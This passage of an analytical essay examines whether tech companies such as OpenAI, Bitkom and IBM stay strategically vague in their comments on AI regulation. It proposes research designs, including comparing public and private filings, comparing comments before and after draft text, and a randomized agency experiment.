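| Size of the harm | No | No | No |
| Support offered | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Replacement wanted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These passages are about as specific as the best public comments on the AI Act. But like those commenters, OpenAI gave no figure for the size of any harm. If companies left out such figures only because the public might see them, one would expect this paper to include some. One paper can't settle whether that is the reason, and OpenAI may have expected that officials could one day have to release it.

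Perrigo contrasts the paper with the public statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was calling for AI regulation around the world in 2023. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". That worry is fair when applied to the proposed exemption, which left "reasonable" undefined and relied heavily on the provider's own assessments. But Perrigo's contrast is mainly between positions rather than levels of detail. In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. A company can support that and consistently argue that GPT-3 isn't high-risk.

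The clearest change in specificity was between a meeting and a paper, neither of which was public. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, three months before the company sent the paper. The Commission's record notes their concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Since both exchanges were private, publicity can't explain why OpenAI was vaguer in June than in September. OpenAI said it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, so it may have become more specific because they asked. Or the employees may have given details in June that the official record and the source left out.

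A proper test would match public and non-public documents by the same company on the same provision, written within a few weeks of each other. OpenAI's paper and Altman's speeches don't meet that standard because they were months apart and addressed different questions. Researchers should also request every document that a chosen set of companies sent to an agency, because the documents that journalists publish are mostly the striking cases.

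If a company's public and non-public letters were equally specific, that would count against strategic vagueness. So would a gap limited to costs and technical details, because the company could well be protecting trade secrets. The most suspicious result would be a non-public letter that named a provision and proposed replacement wording when the public letter did neither. In the earlier invented example, suppose researchers found such letters for 12 of the 24 companies with something to hide and 4 of the 42 without. A company with such a letter would then have a 75 per cent chance of having something to hide, compared with 36 per cent for a company known only to have filed a vague comment.

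That would suggest that the company wanted to keep the details from someone other than the regulator, such as competitors, customers, campaigners or its own association. But even that wouldn't prove that the company meant to mislead the regulator, which received the details.

#### Before and after draft text

If a company was vague because there was no draft to comment on, it should become more specific once a draft is published. Researchers could test this by comparing what each company wrote about the same issue before and after publication, allowing enough time for a considered response. The German digital association Bitkom moved from general principles to comments on individual articles within months, which fits a shortage of time better than a plan to stay vague.

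An overall increase in specificity after a draft is published wouldn't rule out strategic vagueness, since a company that was vague on purpose would also have reason to get specific when a draft threatened its business. Comparing the provisions companies support with those they oppose is more useful. Suppose companies proposed wording for 10 per cent of issues before the draft. If they later did so for 50 per cent of the provisions they broadly supported and 48 per cent of those they opposed, the earlier lack of a draft would explain nearly all the vagueness, and the result would count against strategy. If they still did so for 50 per cent of the provisions they supported but only 15 per cent of those they opposed, strategy would become more plausible, because a company that hopes a provision will fail has no reason to repair it.

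That result could also occur without strategic vagueness. Companies may oppose provisions because they are unfamiliar, and unfamiliar provisions are harder to redraft. To check for this, coders would need to record whether each company already had to follow a similar rule elsewhere.

#### Direct questions

The cleanest test of strategic vagueness would be a randomized experiment run by an agency. The agency would ask a random half of the companies for their views on incident reporting. It would ask the other half which section they would change, what their last ten investigations cost and what deadline they could meet. Companies in this second group could also respond to any question with "we don't have this information" or "we have it but can't share it". Within each group, the agency would promise confidentiality to a random half of the companies.

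If companies gave full answers as soon as someone asked, the likely cause of their earlier vagueness would be the open-ended question, not strategy. If they supplied costs only under a promise of confidentiality, trade secrets would be the better explanation. Many replies of "we don't have this information" would suggest uncertainty. Some of those replies might be false, but a company willing to be vague may be less willing to tick a box next to a statement it knows is untrue.

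The strongest evidence for strategic vagueness would be if large, experienced companies still avoided naming a section or a deadline when asked directly and in confidence. That would rule out the open-ended question and most concerns about secrecy as explanations, but not the possibility that a company disliked being tied to a number.

Two cases hint that officials sometimes receive vague answers because they haven't asked for specifics. After the White House asked for particular regulations, OpenAI named many more rules in its October 2025 letter than it had in March. OpenAI says its 2022 paper to EU officials also followed a request. Neither case was an experiment, and OpenAI had other reasons to know more by October.

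#### High-stakes and low-stakes provisions

If companies are vague because they have limited staff time or put in little effort, they should still be most specific about the provisions that affect them most, since they have the most reason to work on those. If a company is precise about minor rules but vague about one that affects its main product, the vagueness is more likely to be strategic.

Blume and Board's prediction, however, concerns conflict of interest, which is different from stakes. A faster security review may be worth a great deal to a company, but officials who want to buy its software also benefit, so the company has little reason to be vague. Avoiding a duty to publish test results may be worth just as much to the company, but here its interests conflict with the regulator's. The best comparison is therefore between provisions with similar stakes and different levels of conflict.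 If the company is equally specific about both, or more specific about the one it opposes, that counts against strategic concealment. It wouldn't rule out Wagner's theory, which predicts detailed comments on contested, high-stakes rules that a court can review.

Researchers must measure a company's stake in a provision without using its comment, or they risk circular reasoning. They could use a product's share of the company's revenue, or the number of the company's systems that the provision covers. For example, IBM's response to the AI Act was precise about the definition of AI and vague about employment software. That looks suspicious only if IBM expected to earn a lot from employment software, and researchers can't tell that from the letter.

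Researchers could mistake unfamiliarity for strategic vagueness here too. As in the Action Plan letters, companies often have less experience with the rules they oppose than with the programmes they want to improve. A fair comparison would use two rules that the same company has followed for at least a year, one it wants to keep and one it wants to remove.
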